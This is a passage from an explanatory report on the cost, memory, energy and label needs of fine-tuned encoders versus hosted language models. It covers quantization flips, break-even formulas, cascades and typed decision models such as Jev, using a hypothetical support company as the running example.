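Dettmers and colleagues report that QLoRA matches full 16-bit fine-tuning if every large matrix in the model gets an adapter. Their direct comparisons with full fine-tuning used models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the evidence is weaker for the 65-billion-parameter model. Cersosimo more recently showed that a similar method works for small models on a modest GPU. On 108 questions held back from training, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B by 26.9 points and that of SmolLM2 135M by 5.6 points. With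 so few questions, the smaller gain could be due to chance.

For the support company, this puts fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model within reach of a desktop GPU with 24 gigabytes.

### Quantization

Quantization also saves memory when a model is in use. A simple version processes one block of weights at a time. It divides each weight by the largest absolute value in the block, multiplies by the largest whole number the format can hold, and rounds. The software stores the rounded numbers and the block's largest absolute value, which it needs to reverse the scaling.

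Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.50 and another is 0.20. With 8 bits and whole numbers from −127 to 127, the second weight becomes 127 × 0.20 / 0.50 = 50.8, which rounds to 51 and converts back to 0.201. With 4 bits and whole numbers from −7 to 7, it becomes 2.8, which rounds to 3 and converts back to 0.214. If the block also contained a weight of 5.0, the 4-bit version of 0.20 would round to zero. Quantization methods therefore use small blocks, often of 64 weights, so that one unusually large weight makes few others less accurate. Storing a 32-bit constant for each block of 64 adds half a bit per weight.

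The weights of Llama 3.1 8B shrink from 16 GB to about 8 GB at 8 bits per weight and 4 GB at 4 bits. Real 4-bit versions often take 5 or 6 GB because of the extra constants and because many programs leave the input and output layers in 16-bit form. On the 24-gigabyte card, 8-bit weights would leave room for 12 users instead of five, with 8,192 tokens each. The cache stays the same size unless the software quantizes it too.

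### Same accuracy, different answers

Developers usually justify a compressed model by showing that its accuracy is close to the original's. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested whether the answers also stay the same. They define flips as the share of test items whose answers change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after compression. The table gives some of their results for the chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

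| Model and compression | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit weights only | 63.2% | −0.01 points | 0.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit weights and calculations | 63.2% | −0.55 points | 3.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, 4-bit weights and calculations | 63.2% | −0.78 points | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | 47.2% | −0.58 points | 8.3% |
| Yi 6B, 8-bit weights and calculations | 63.0% | 0.00 points | 3.6% |

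In the third row, about 32 of every 1,000 questions went from right to wrong and 24 went from wrong to right. The accuracy figure shows only the net loss of eight.

Dutta and colleagues suggest that rounding errors correct so many answers because a model's wrong answers tend to be close decisions. They measured the gap in probability between the model's preferred option and its second choice. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average gap was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances are more likely to change close decisions, so they change a larger share of the wrong answers, some of them to the right option.

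Whether flips matter depends on the use. If the support company is choosing its first model and its test messages resemble the real ones, a compressed model with the same accuracy, kinds of error and results for each group of customers is just as good as the original. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the test closely matches the task. But if the company compresses a model it already uses, some messages that used to reach the right team will start going to the wrong one, and staff may have built routines around the old behaviour.

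Dutta and colleagues also argue that flips are a sign of damage on other tasks. They had GPT-4 grade the models' answers to 80 two-part conversation prompts out of ten. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 in the 4-bit version. But it also fell to 7.23 in the version with almost no flips, and two compressed versions of Llama 2 13B scored about 0.3 points higher than the original. Much of the difference could therefore be noise in GPT-4's grading. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found more mistakes and ignored instructions in the compressed versions of the 70B model, though they call this reading subjective.

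Newer compression methods cause fewer flips but don't eliminate them. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh (2026) analysed 1,707 published comparisons of a compressed model with its original on one task. For community-made versions of models from 2023, the median flip rate was 13.7 percent of items and the median change in accuracy was 2.6 points. For one vendor's versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the medians were 4.8 percent and 0.9 points. In both groups, the median flip rate was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

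Other tests found little or no change in most overall scores. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters lost at most 3.1 points on four benchmarks, and the confidence intervals at different precisions always overlapped. But each score had a margin of about 2 points, so the result can't rule out a small loss. The researchers warn against concluding that quantization is safe, arguing that the way a model's reasoning fails can change even when its accuracy holds. Kannekanti and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B retrieved the hidden number from long texts every time, with both 4-bit and 8-bit weights. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that only 11.4 percent of changes in overall bias scores were statistically significant, and that bias was as likely to fall as to rise. Even where a score did not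 change significantly, 13 to 21 percent of responses flipped on three of the datasets.

Some flips occur even without compression, because a model's output can change slightly when the software groups requests differently. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressing an encoder, therefore reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and item orders and counts the resulting flips. Without this baseline, a practitioner may wrongly attribute such flips to quantization.

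Flips also determine how many test items a comparison needs. Singh gives a formula for showing that two models' accuracies differ by less than a chosen margin m:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √(share of flips) / m)²

The two constants correspond to a 5 percent chance of wrongly declaring the models equivalent and an 80 percent chance of declaring them equivalent if they are equally accurate. With flips on 4.8 percent of items and a margin of 2 points, n is about 740, so the support company's 500 test messages would be too few. A margin of 1 point needs four times as many items as a margin of 2. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a margin in advance.

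Small differences between compression methods are even less reliable. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular 4-bit methods, both use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Across five such samples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.3 percent on 1,000 arithmetic problems with GPTQ and 73.7 percent with AWQ, yet on 17.7 percent of the problems only one of the two versions was correct. In five of eight such comparisons, which method scored higher depended on the sample.

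Compressing the cache can damage a model's reasoning even when its final answers are correct. Some compression methods delete the entries of tokens that seem unimportant. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) reports that the best of these methods still reached many correct answers on competition mathematics, but most of those answers came with invalid or incomplete reasoning. This may not matter to a company that needs only a category, but one that shows the reasoning to a customer or an auditor should check it separately.

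### Hosted models and published figures

When a company prompts a hosted model, the provider buys or rents this memory, and the company pays for it through the price per token. Cache memory limits how many requests a GPU can process together, so a model with a large cache costs more per request to run. The provider also chooses the precision, and *Forty Questions* found that some providers don't disclose it.

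Peak memory is the useful figure for a company that runs a model itself, because exceeding the available memory even briefly is enough to stop a program. The formulas give a lower bound on this peak. When Kannekanti and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on a 64K-token text, the cache took 3.5 GiB, but peak memory use was 4.6 GiB more than the weights alone.

Evaluations should report peak memory along with the precision of the weights and cache, the length of the texts in tokens, the number of simultaneous requests, and whether the serving software reserves memory in advance. The server in the forum log always reserved 13.11 GiB, whether its owner set the maximum length to 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. Only the number of full-length requests it could hold changed, from 13 to 6 to 3. In such a case, the total reflects the server's settings rather than how much memory the model requires.

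Manik and Wang's figure of 14.9 GB for Gemma-4-E4B applies to one request at a time, so it doesn't show how many customers a 16 GB card could serve at once.

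## Money and energy per request

Providers of hosted models charge by the token, so one request costs

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

A company that runs its own model pays for machine time:

cost = processing time × price of the machine per second

It also pays for labelling, training and set-up before the first request arrives. These costs are the same for a thousand requests as for a billion, so running a model pays off only above a certain volume:

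break-even volume = extra fixed cost ÷ saving per request

The fixed cost is "extra" because prompting has fixed costs too, such as writing the instructions and labelling a test set. Upkeep, such as retraining the model and fixing faults, comes out of the saving every month:

months to break even = extra fixed cost ÷ (requests per month × saving per request − monthly upkeep)

If upkeep is larger than the monthly saving, the company never breaks even.

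Companies once had the middle option of paying OpenAI to fine-tune one of its hosted models. By September 2026, OpenAI had closed that service to new users and was winding it down.

### Three encoders against two hosted models

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, measured quality, latency and running cost for both options. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and the hosted models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sorted texts from four public datasets:

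- IMDB has film reviews, which are positive or negative.
- SST-2 has single sentences and phrases from film reviews, with the same two labels.
- AG News has news items on four topics.
- DBPedia has short descriptions of things in 14 categories, such as companies, villages and plants.

Valdes Gonzalez fine-tuned each encoder three times from different random starting points, and ran each hosted model three times with a zero-shot prompt and three times with a few-shot prompt containing one example per category. Both prompts included an instruction to answer with a single digit. The encoders ran on a machine in Google's cloud with two processor cores, 2 GiB of memory and no GPU.

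At 22 January 2026 prices, this machine cost $53 per million seconds. RoBERTa took 0.622 seconds for the median IMDB review, so a million reviews cost $32.98. GPT-4o read 333 tokens per review at $2.50 per million tokens and wrote one token at $10 per million, so a million reviews cost $842.78. The table gives the average macro F1 in percent and the cost per million requests.

| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | DBPedia |
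|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.7, $12 | 93.5, $5 | 94.1, $6 | 99.4, $7 |
| BERT | 93.4, $25 | 94.4, $8 | 94.4, $10 | 99.4, $11 |
| RoBERTa | 94.8, $33 | 93.6, $7 | 94.6, $10 | 99.3, $11 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 96.1, $843 | 87.0, $192 | 87.9, $276 | 96.1, $463 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 96.2, $1,538 | 90.5, $387 | 89.7, $904 | 97.1, $1,903 |
| Claude, zero-shot | 96.5, $1,175 | 91.8, $327 | 91.4, $441 | 98.8, $752 |
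| Claude, few-shot | 96.5, $2,120 | 94.4, $600 | 90.6, $1,272 | 98.4, $2,702 |

The hosted models were better only on IMDB. On AG News, all three encoders beat the best hosted result by almost three points or more, at a small fraction of the price.

Adding examples to the prompt often raised costs with little or no improvement in score. The model had to process the examples again with every request. On IMDB, they raised GPT-4o's score by 0.05 points and its cost by $695 per million reviews. On AG News and DBPedia, they lowered Claude's score and made it roughly three or more times as expensive. On SST-2, however, they raised both hosted models' scores by about three points.

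If an encoder has $5,000 of extra fixed costs, RoBERTa breaks even with zero-shot GPT-4o on IMDB after about 6.2 million reviews. The support company, with a million messages a month, would break even in just over six months if its messages were as long as the reviews and its model needed no upkeep. But eight hours of an engineer's time each month, at $100 an hour, would use up nearly all of the $810 monthly saving. GPT-4o costs so much less per request for texts as short as those in SST-2 that BERT needs 27 million requests to break even.

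### Weak points in the comparison

The encoder costs in the table leave out training and labelling. Training was cheap because RoBERTa needed only one pass through the IMDB data, which took about eight minutes on an A100 GPU. The encoders learned from 25,000 labelled reviews on IMDB and 560,000 labelled descriptions on DBPedia. Those labels came free with the datasets, but a company would have to label its own messages. Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, put the cost of human labelling for one RoBERTa model at about $11,000, based on 2023 prices. With that as the fixed cost, the IMDB break-even rises to 13.6 million reviews.

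The break-even formula also treats the two models' answers as equally good. On IMDB, GPT-4o made about 12,700 fewer mistakes per million reviews than RoBERTa and cost $810 more, or about 6 cents for each mistake avoided. The support company loses 50 cents per mistake. If the differences in mistakes and cost were the same for its messages as for film reviews, it should have chosen GPT-4o at any volume, even at January's prices. Fine-tuned encoders are the better choice for this task only for users who lose less than about 6 cents per mistake, although Valdes Gonzalez calls them the dominant choice.

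Differences in quality can also work in the encoder's favour. To include them, the saving per request becomes

saving = difference in running cost + difference in error rate × cost of a mistake

On AG News, RoBERTa made about 32,600 fewer mistakes per million items than zero-shot Claude. If each mistake costs 50 cents, using RoBERTa saves $16,300 per million items from avoided mistakes and $431 in fees. Together, these savings would cover $5,000 of fixed costs for the encoder after about 300,000 items.

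Some of the quality scores may be misleading. The three parts of SST-2 that Valdes Gonzalez used add up to 67,349 items, exactly the size of that dataset's public training set, which contains both whole sentences and fragments of them. Dividing that set at random would put fragments of many test sentences into the training data and give the encoders an unfair advantage. On IMDB, the hosted models may have had the advantage, because the reviews have been public since 2011 and could have been in those models' training data.

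According to the abstract, the encoders had 10 to 100 times lower cost and latency than the hosted models. The cost gap was at least that large, but the latency gap was much smaller, and on IMDB GPT-4o was faster than two of the encoders:

| IMDB, latency in milliseconds | p50 | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 235 | 519 | 656 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 345 | 546 | 901 |
| BERT | 480 | 1,122 | 1,207 |
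| RoBERTa | 622 | 1,467 | 1,699 |
| Claude, zero-shot | 1,313 | 1,869 | 2,568 |

Film reviews are long, so the encoders take a while to process them on two CPU cores. On the three datasets with shorter texts, the encoders' median latency was about two to four times lower than GPT-4o's and up to 14 times lower than Claude's. An encoder would run much faster on a GPU, but each second of machine time would cost more.

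The cost formula counts only the time the machine spends processing requests. RoBERTa takes about 173 hours to process a million IMDB reviews, which comes to $33 under the formula. A company that keeps one such machine on for a 30-day month, so that no customer has to wait for it to start up, would pay about $137 at the same prices.

### The same comparison at current prices

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer current, and they were not the cheapest hosted models even in January 2026. In *SESR-Eval*, the much cheaper GPT-4.1 mini had already matched more expensive models at screening research papers. Prices have since fallen by far more than the moderate cuts that Valdes Gonzalez argues are unlikely to reverse the study's conclusions. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that GPT-6 Luna came out in September 2026 at 10 cents per million input tokens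 and 50 cents per million output tokens. Its input price is one twenty-fifth of GPT-4o's.

The next table applies Luna's prices to the number of tokens that GPT-4o used with the zero-shot prompt. All costs are per million requests.

| Dataset | Encoder with the highest F1 | GPT-4o | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | $32.98 (RoBERTa) | $842.78 | $33.81 |
| SST-2 | $7.79 (BERT) | $192.48 | $7.80 |
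| AG News | $10.00 (RoBERTa) | $276.00 | $11.14 |
| DBPedia | $10.77 (BERT) | $463.20 | $18.63 |

On IMDB, RoBERTa now costs 83 cents less than Luna per million reviews. With $5,000 of fixed costs, it would break even after about six billion reviews, or 500 years at a million a month. For jobs that can wait, OpenAI's half-price batch processing would make Luna cheaper than RoBERTa from the first review.

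The calculation assumes that Luna splits text into about as many tokens as GPT-4o and writes only the digit. Many current models write hidden reasoning first, and providers bill it as output. A hundred reasoning tokens per review would add $50 per million reviews, more than the rest of Luna's bill. Users can avoid this charge if the model lets them turn reasoning off. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), an evaluation on legal documents, turned it off for a Luna model.

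Even at equal running costs, the two options differ in other ways. A company would still have to test Luna's accuracy on its own messages, and on AG News the encoders' advantage in quality was worth far more than their advantage in price. With an encoder, the company also has a fixed copy of the model and keeps customers' messages on machines it controls. For short texts and fixed categories, these are now better reasons than fees to fine-tune an encoder.

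Long instructions can cost more than the messages they accompany. Suppose the support company sends Luna 2,000 tokens of instructions with each 100-token message and gets a two-token answer. A million messages would cost $211, including $200 for the instructions. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has recently processed and stored. If this discount applied to the instructions every time, the total would fall to about $31.

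### Cost per task instead of price per token

Price per token is a poor guide to total cost when models write different amounts. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, found similar success rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning effort. In the standard version of the test, Claude wrote 7,326 tokens for each task it solved and Gemini wrote 1,584. At the same price per token, Claude's output would have cost 4.6 times as much per solved task.

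A model with a low list price can still be expensive to use. GPT-5-nano's list price was 5 cents per million input tokens, but *Switchcraft* (2026) found that its hidden reasoning raised the cost of a query well above what that price suggests. The same study found that another model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produced about twice as many input tokens as usual. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 336 pairs of models and tasks, in which the model with the lower list price cost more about a third of the time.

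A better measure is the cost of a finished task:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per solved task, while one that costs 15 cents per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs about 17. Cost per solved task suits work where the user can recognise a failure and try again, such as repairing software that has to pass a set of tests. It suits the support company less well, because nobody notices a misdirected message until it has reached the wrong team.

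Failed attempts also raised the cost per usable answer for Mathur and colleagues, who tried to save money by putting several survey answers into each request to GPT-3.5, so that the answers shared one set of instructions. Sorting 10,000 answers cost $4.80 in groups of 20 and $3.40 in groups of 50. But GPT-3.5 gave no category for 41.5 percent of the answers in groups of 50, compared with 3.8 percent in groups of 20. Per thousand answers that did get a category, the cost was therefore 58 cents in groups of 50 and 50 cents in groups of 20.

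### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The costs of agents vary so much that ranking them by accuracy is little help in choosing one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy and cost side by side for nine models on nine benchmarks, including programming, web browsing and airline customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. At the prices used in the paper, from 24 September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

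Each benchmark's Pareto frontier is a line through the models that offer the best accuracy for their cost. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. In the other eight, a user could have had at least the same accuracy for less money. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 solved 30 percent of the tasks and o4-mini solved 27 percent at about a fifth of the cost. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier in seven benchmarks, but a very cheap model can be on the frontier with a low score because nothing else costs as little.

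Cost also depends on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and decides when to call it again. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, with accuracies two points apart. Because the models differed as well as the scaffolds, this comparison can't isolate the scaffold's effect, although Kapoor and colleagues cite it as an example of that effect. They also compared a general-purpose scaffold with task-specific ones on three benchmarks. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons but usually less accurate.

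More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons of the same model at two effort levels, the higher level gave equal or lower accuracy. Some of these results may be due to chance, because the leaderboard usually records only one attempt per task, as *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out.

Newer models seem to make better use of the extra effort. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as co-workers in an organisation, found in November 2026 that the models whose reasoning grew most also improved most. The extra reasoning raised the cost of a GPT-6 Astra run from $1.70 to $7.33. The cost per successful run ranged from $0.38 for DeepSeek 4.1 at low effort to $14.67 for Astra at maximum effort. But long reasoning isn't always necessary. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort passed 55.1 percent of runs with an average of six reasoning tokens per run, while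 Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort passed 55.3 percent with an average of 41,299.

Lowering a model's effort setting can increase the cost per solved task. In one part of *ScrambleToolBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. The count includes tokens from failed attempts, and the model failed more often at low effort.

Published costs go out of date as soon as a provider changes its prices. OpenAI's o3, for example, became 80 percent cheaper after its release. An evaluation that also reports token counts lets readers recalculate the cost, but a single total isn't enough, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent working on programming tasks at low effort had this breakdown at the list prices of Kimi K3:

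| | New input | Stored input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| Share of cost | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |

Most of the tokens were text the provider had already processed, while the small amount of output made up more than half the bill.

### Sending only doubtful cases to a second model

A company doesn't have to choose one model for every request. It can send each message to a cheap model first and pass it to an expensive one only if the cheap model is unsure. Engineers call this a cascade, and an early example for language models was FrugalGPT, from 2023. On average, a request costs

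cost = cost of the first model + share passed on × cost of the second model

Mathur and colleagues, then at Walmart, tried this on survey answers with 16 possible topics. They trained RoBERTa on 21,000 labelled answers and used another 9,000 to check it. On about 10,000 new answers, RoBERTa had an F1 of 96 percent, compared with 79 percent for GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt and 83 percent with the best one. RoBERTa took 12 minutes on a T4 GPU, while GPT-3.5 took two to six hours, depending on the prompt.

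In the cascade, GPT-3.5 sorted only the answers for which RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5. F1 rose to 97.5 percent, and the inference cost was 4.4 percent of that of using GPT-3.5 for every answer.

GPT-3.5, though much weaker overall, could improve on RoBERTa because it only had to do better on the few answers in which RoBERTa had low confidence. If the cost share roughly matches the share of answers passed on, GPT-3.5 classified about 440 of the 10,000. To raise the total correct from about 9,600 to 9,750, it had to get about 150 more of those 440 right than RoBERTa did. That is plausible, because RoBERTa's estimated chance of being right was below one half for each of them.

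The 4.4 percent figure makes the saving look larger than it was. GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt cost only $16 for all 10,000 answers, so the cascade saved about $15, while the labels for RoBERTa cost an estimated $11,000. The company would need around seven million answers to recover that through lower fees alone. The main benefit was fewer mistakes. If each mistake cost 50 cents, as at the support company, an error rate 13 points lower than GPT-3.5's best would pay for the labels after about 170,000 answers, and RoBERTa alone would achieve that. Mathur and colleagues don't explain how they chose the threshold of 0.5. If they chose it because it gave the best result on these same answers, the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

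At current prices, a cascade saves the most when both models are hosted and one costs far more than the other. In the earlier worked example, the small model's fees were 15 cents per 1,000 messages and the large model's were $15. Sending every message to the small model and a tenth of them on to the large one would cost $1.65 per 1,000. A cascade from RoBERTa to Luna would save nothing on film reviews, since the two models cost about the same, and would make sense only if Luna was better on the doubtful reviews.

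In a cascade, the first model needs useful confidence scores, which many providers don't supply. Some customers also have to wait for both models in turn. If the first model forwards 4.4 percent of messages to the second, p95 latency hardly changes, but p99 latency includes the time both models take.

Some systems divide a task among several models in fixed roles, for example with one model planning and another checking the result. Finding a good combination is expensive because each added role multiplies the number of combinations, and a team has to run each one to see how well its models work together. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Model for Which Role?*, examined systems with up to 1,681 combinations. Their search method chooses which combination to test next by weighing the information the test might provide against its cost. It found most of the combinations on the Pareto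 frontier for about 30 percent of the cost of testing every combination.

### Energy

The energy a request uses depends on the machine's power and on how many requests share it:

energy per request = average power ÷ requests per second

A GPU that draws 700 watts uses 700 joules per request if it handles one request a second and 7 joules if it handles 100. An energy figure should therefore be reported with the same details as a latency figure. NVIDIA measures efficiency in tokens per second per kilowatt, which is the inverse of energy per token. One token per second per kilowatt corresponds to 1,000 joules per token.

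Valdes Gonzalez argues that encoders use much less energy than large hosted models but does not measure energy use. Timings allow a rough estimate for one encoder. In Mathur and colleagues' test, RoBERTa took 72 milliseconds per survey answer on a T4 GPU, which draws at most 70 watts, so the GPU used at most 5 joules per answer. A million answers would use at most 1.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 21 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

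Models that generate text can use far more energy. In Manik and Wang's test on an H100 GPU, Gemma-4-E4B took 0.19 seconds per science question, and the larger Gemma-4-26B-A4B took 3.4 seconds. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, so a million questions would use up to 37 kilowatt-hours with the smaller model and 661 with the larger one. These upper limits cover only the GPU, which seldom draws full power when it handles one request at a time. Batching would reduce the energy per question, but the rest of the computer and its cooling add to the total.

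Two public projects, AI Energy Score and the ML.ENERGY Benchmark, measure the energy that GPUs use while running open models. A company with its own GPU can do the same with NVIDIA's software, which reports how much power the card is drawing. Users of a hosted model can't measure its energy use, and its price is a poor substitute. For example, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, but that doesn't mean each request used 80 percent less electricity.

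## How much labelled data a model needs

The encoders in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison learned from up to 560,000 labelled texts. A company with 200 labelled messages can't expect the same scores, because a fine-tuned model's accuracy depends on how many examples it learned from.

Published comparisons often use far more labels than most teams have. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) compared ready-made encoders with prompted models. Two of the encoders were trained on parliamentary speeches, one on 13,000 examples labelled by sentiment and the other on about 30,000 labelled by topic. The encoders beat most prompted models at classifying texts by topic or genre. On sentiment, most prompted models did as well or better without any training examples. These results help a team with tens of thousands of labels,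 but they don't show which model a team with 200 labels should choose.

### Learning curves that cross

A learning curve plots a model's accuracy against the number of labelled examples in its training set. Suppose the support company is considering two models whose learning curves follow these invented formulas, where n is the number of labelled messages:

accuracy of model A = 97 − 200 / √n percent

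accuracy of model B = 92 − 60 / √n percent

The company could also prompt a hosted model, which gets 88 percent of messages right without any training examples. The table gives all three accuracies in percent, with the best in bold.

| Labelled messages | Model A | Model B | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.7 | 83.5 | **88.0** |
| 200 | 82.9 | 87.8 | **88.0** |
| 500 | 88.1 | **89.3** | 88.0 |
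| 1,000 | **90.7** | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| 5,000 | **94.2** | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| 20,000 | **95.6** | 91.6 | 88.0 |

The prompted model is the best choice up to about 225 labels. Model B is best from there to about 780 labels, and model A is best above that. A benchmark that trained both models on 20,000 examples would put A four points ahead of B. If the company chose A because of that ranking but had only 200 labels, it would send about 51,000 more messages a month to the wrong team than with the prompted model.

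The slope of a learning curve shows how much accuracy a model would gain from more labels. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 labels would raise model A's accuracy by 3.5 points, which would save the company about $17,500 a month at 50 cents per mistake. If each label takes 20 seconds of staff time, the 4,000 extra labels would cost less than $700.

### How many labels it takes to match a prompt

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) investigated how many labelled examples a fine-tuned model needs to outperform a prompted one. They tested eight models on eight English text datasets. The encoders were BERT and RoBERTa, and the prompted models included GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained on subsets ranging from 10 examples to the full dataset, and repeated each encoder's training 100 times.

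Each comparison has two break-even points. At the average break-even point, the fine-tuned model's mean score passes the prompted model's. The cautious break-even point allows for variation between runs by requiring the fine-tuned model's mean minus one standard deviation to exceed the prompted model's mean plus one standard deviation. The table compares the best encoder with the best prompted model and lists the average point first, then the cautious one.

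| Dataset and task | Labels to match a plain prompt | Labels to match a prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, sentiment | 350, 900 | 9,000, 20,000 |
| MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same | 350, 500 | 375, 700 |
| CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical | 350, 700 | 500, never |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4,250, 6,000 | 5,000, never |
| AG News, 4 topics | 40, 60 | 300, 800 |
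| TREC, 6 types of question | 30, 50 | 250, 600 |
| SNIPS, 7 kinds of request | 30, 40 | 50, never |
| DBPedia, 14 topics | 40, 40 | 50, 100 |

Pecher and colleagues conclude that a small specialised model needs about 100 labels on average to match a general one, and 100 to 200 percent more when they account for variation between runs. But the number varies widely between tasks. To match a plain prompt, the encoders needed 30 to 40 labels on the four datasets with several categories, and 350 to 4,250 on the four with two. The number of categories may not be the cause, because the two groups also contain different kinds of task. The datasets with several categories involve identifying a topic or an intention, while three of the two-category datasets involve grammar, paraphrase or the content of a passage.

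"Never" means that the encoder did not reach the cautious break-even point even with the full dataset. Much of the variation came from the prompted models, whose scores depended on which examples were in the prompt. On SNIPS, the encoder broke even on average with 50 labels but did not reach the cautious point with all 15,000.

The support company's task most resembles SNIPS, so these results suggest that a few dozen labels would be enough to match a plain prompt. That estimate is probably too low now, because the break-even point depends on the prompted model as much as on the encoder, and the prompted models in this test were small or are now old. They also all received the same prompt, which Pecher and colleagues had developed on Mistral 7B. In the invented example, raising the prompted model's accuracy from 88 to 92 percent would move model A's break-even point from about 500 labels to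 1,600, and model B would never match the prompted model.

Pecher and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the larger models, with instructions included in the training examples. With 10 labels, these models scored nearly as well as they did with the full dataset. The encoders needed 20,000 labels to match them on SST2, but only 40 on SNIPS.

### Typed decision models

A newer kind of model sorts texts without any labelled examples and returns probabilities instead of writing an answer. As *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines it, a decision model reads a text, a question and a list of options, and outputs a probability for every option in one pass. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the calculation. The model assigns each option j a score z_j and converts the scores into probabilities:

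p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_l / T)

The sum runs over all the options, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. If T is 1 and a customer's message scores 2 for billing, 1 for delivery, 0 for passwords and −1 for stolen accounts, the probabilities are about 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent. These models are "typed" because the user chooses the type of answer, such as one option from a list, yes or no, or a level on a scale.

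A fine-tuned encoder can choose only among the categories in its training data. With a typed decision model, the company's software sends the categories with each message, so staff can add a team without retraining it.

TypeSafe AI released one such model, Jev, in September 2026. The company's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev can't hallucinate. It can only give answers from the list, but it can still choose the wrong one. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) puts Jev's price at 4.2 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and notes that its architecture and training data are not public. Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft have since released models of the same kind.

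In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested how often a model given only a prompt can replace a trained one. They substituted Jev for the model in each of 24 papers from the main NLP conferences, kept the paper's label definitions and scoring, and kept or rebuilt its test data. On 12 of the resulting 46 English test sets, Jev with only a prompt beat the paper's method or came within half a point of it.

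A team deciding whether to label data can learn more by splitting the 46 test sets according to whether the paper's method had learned from the task's labelled data. Jev matched the paper's method on all 8 test sets where that method had not learned from the labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. Jev also matched five of the six methods for two-category tasks, but all five were among the eight that had not learned from the labels. Šuppa and Kopčan chose the papers by hand and deliberately included many hard cases, so the shares would be different in a random sample.

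Where Jev fell short, the most common cause identified was a labelling rule that can't be inferred from the label's name. In one set of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label according to its literal meaning and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. The support company may have similar rules. For example, its staff might send refund requests for late parcels to the delivery team, though the word "refund" suggests billing. Writing the rules into the prompt added only 2.5 points on average in a test on 20 sets of questions.

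### What 500 labels add

Šuppa and Kopčan then tested several ways of using up to 500 training labels on 13 tasks where Jev had scored below the paper's method. They compared the methods by how much of the difference each one made up:

share of gap closed = (score − prompt-only score) / (paper's score − prompt-only score)

One task was to decide whether a social media post supports, opposes or is neutral towards a claim. Jev scored 60.7 with a prompt alone, and the paper's method scored 81.2. An encoder trained on the 500 labels scored 69.8, which is 9.1 points above Jev and 44 percent of the way from Jev's score to that of the paper's method.

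A search for better questions raised Jev's score to 77.0 and closed 80 percent of the gap without changing Jev's weights. A language model writes many versions of the question, and Jev answers each version for 400 of the labelled examples. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then learns to predict the right label from Jev's probabilities. The language model is shown which questions worked best and where they failed, and it writes 20 new ones. After four rounds, the search keeps the questions that do best on separate labelled examples.

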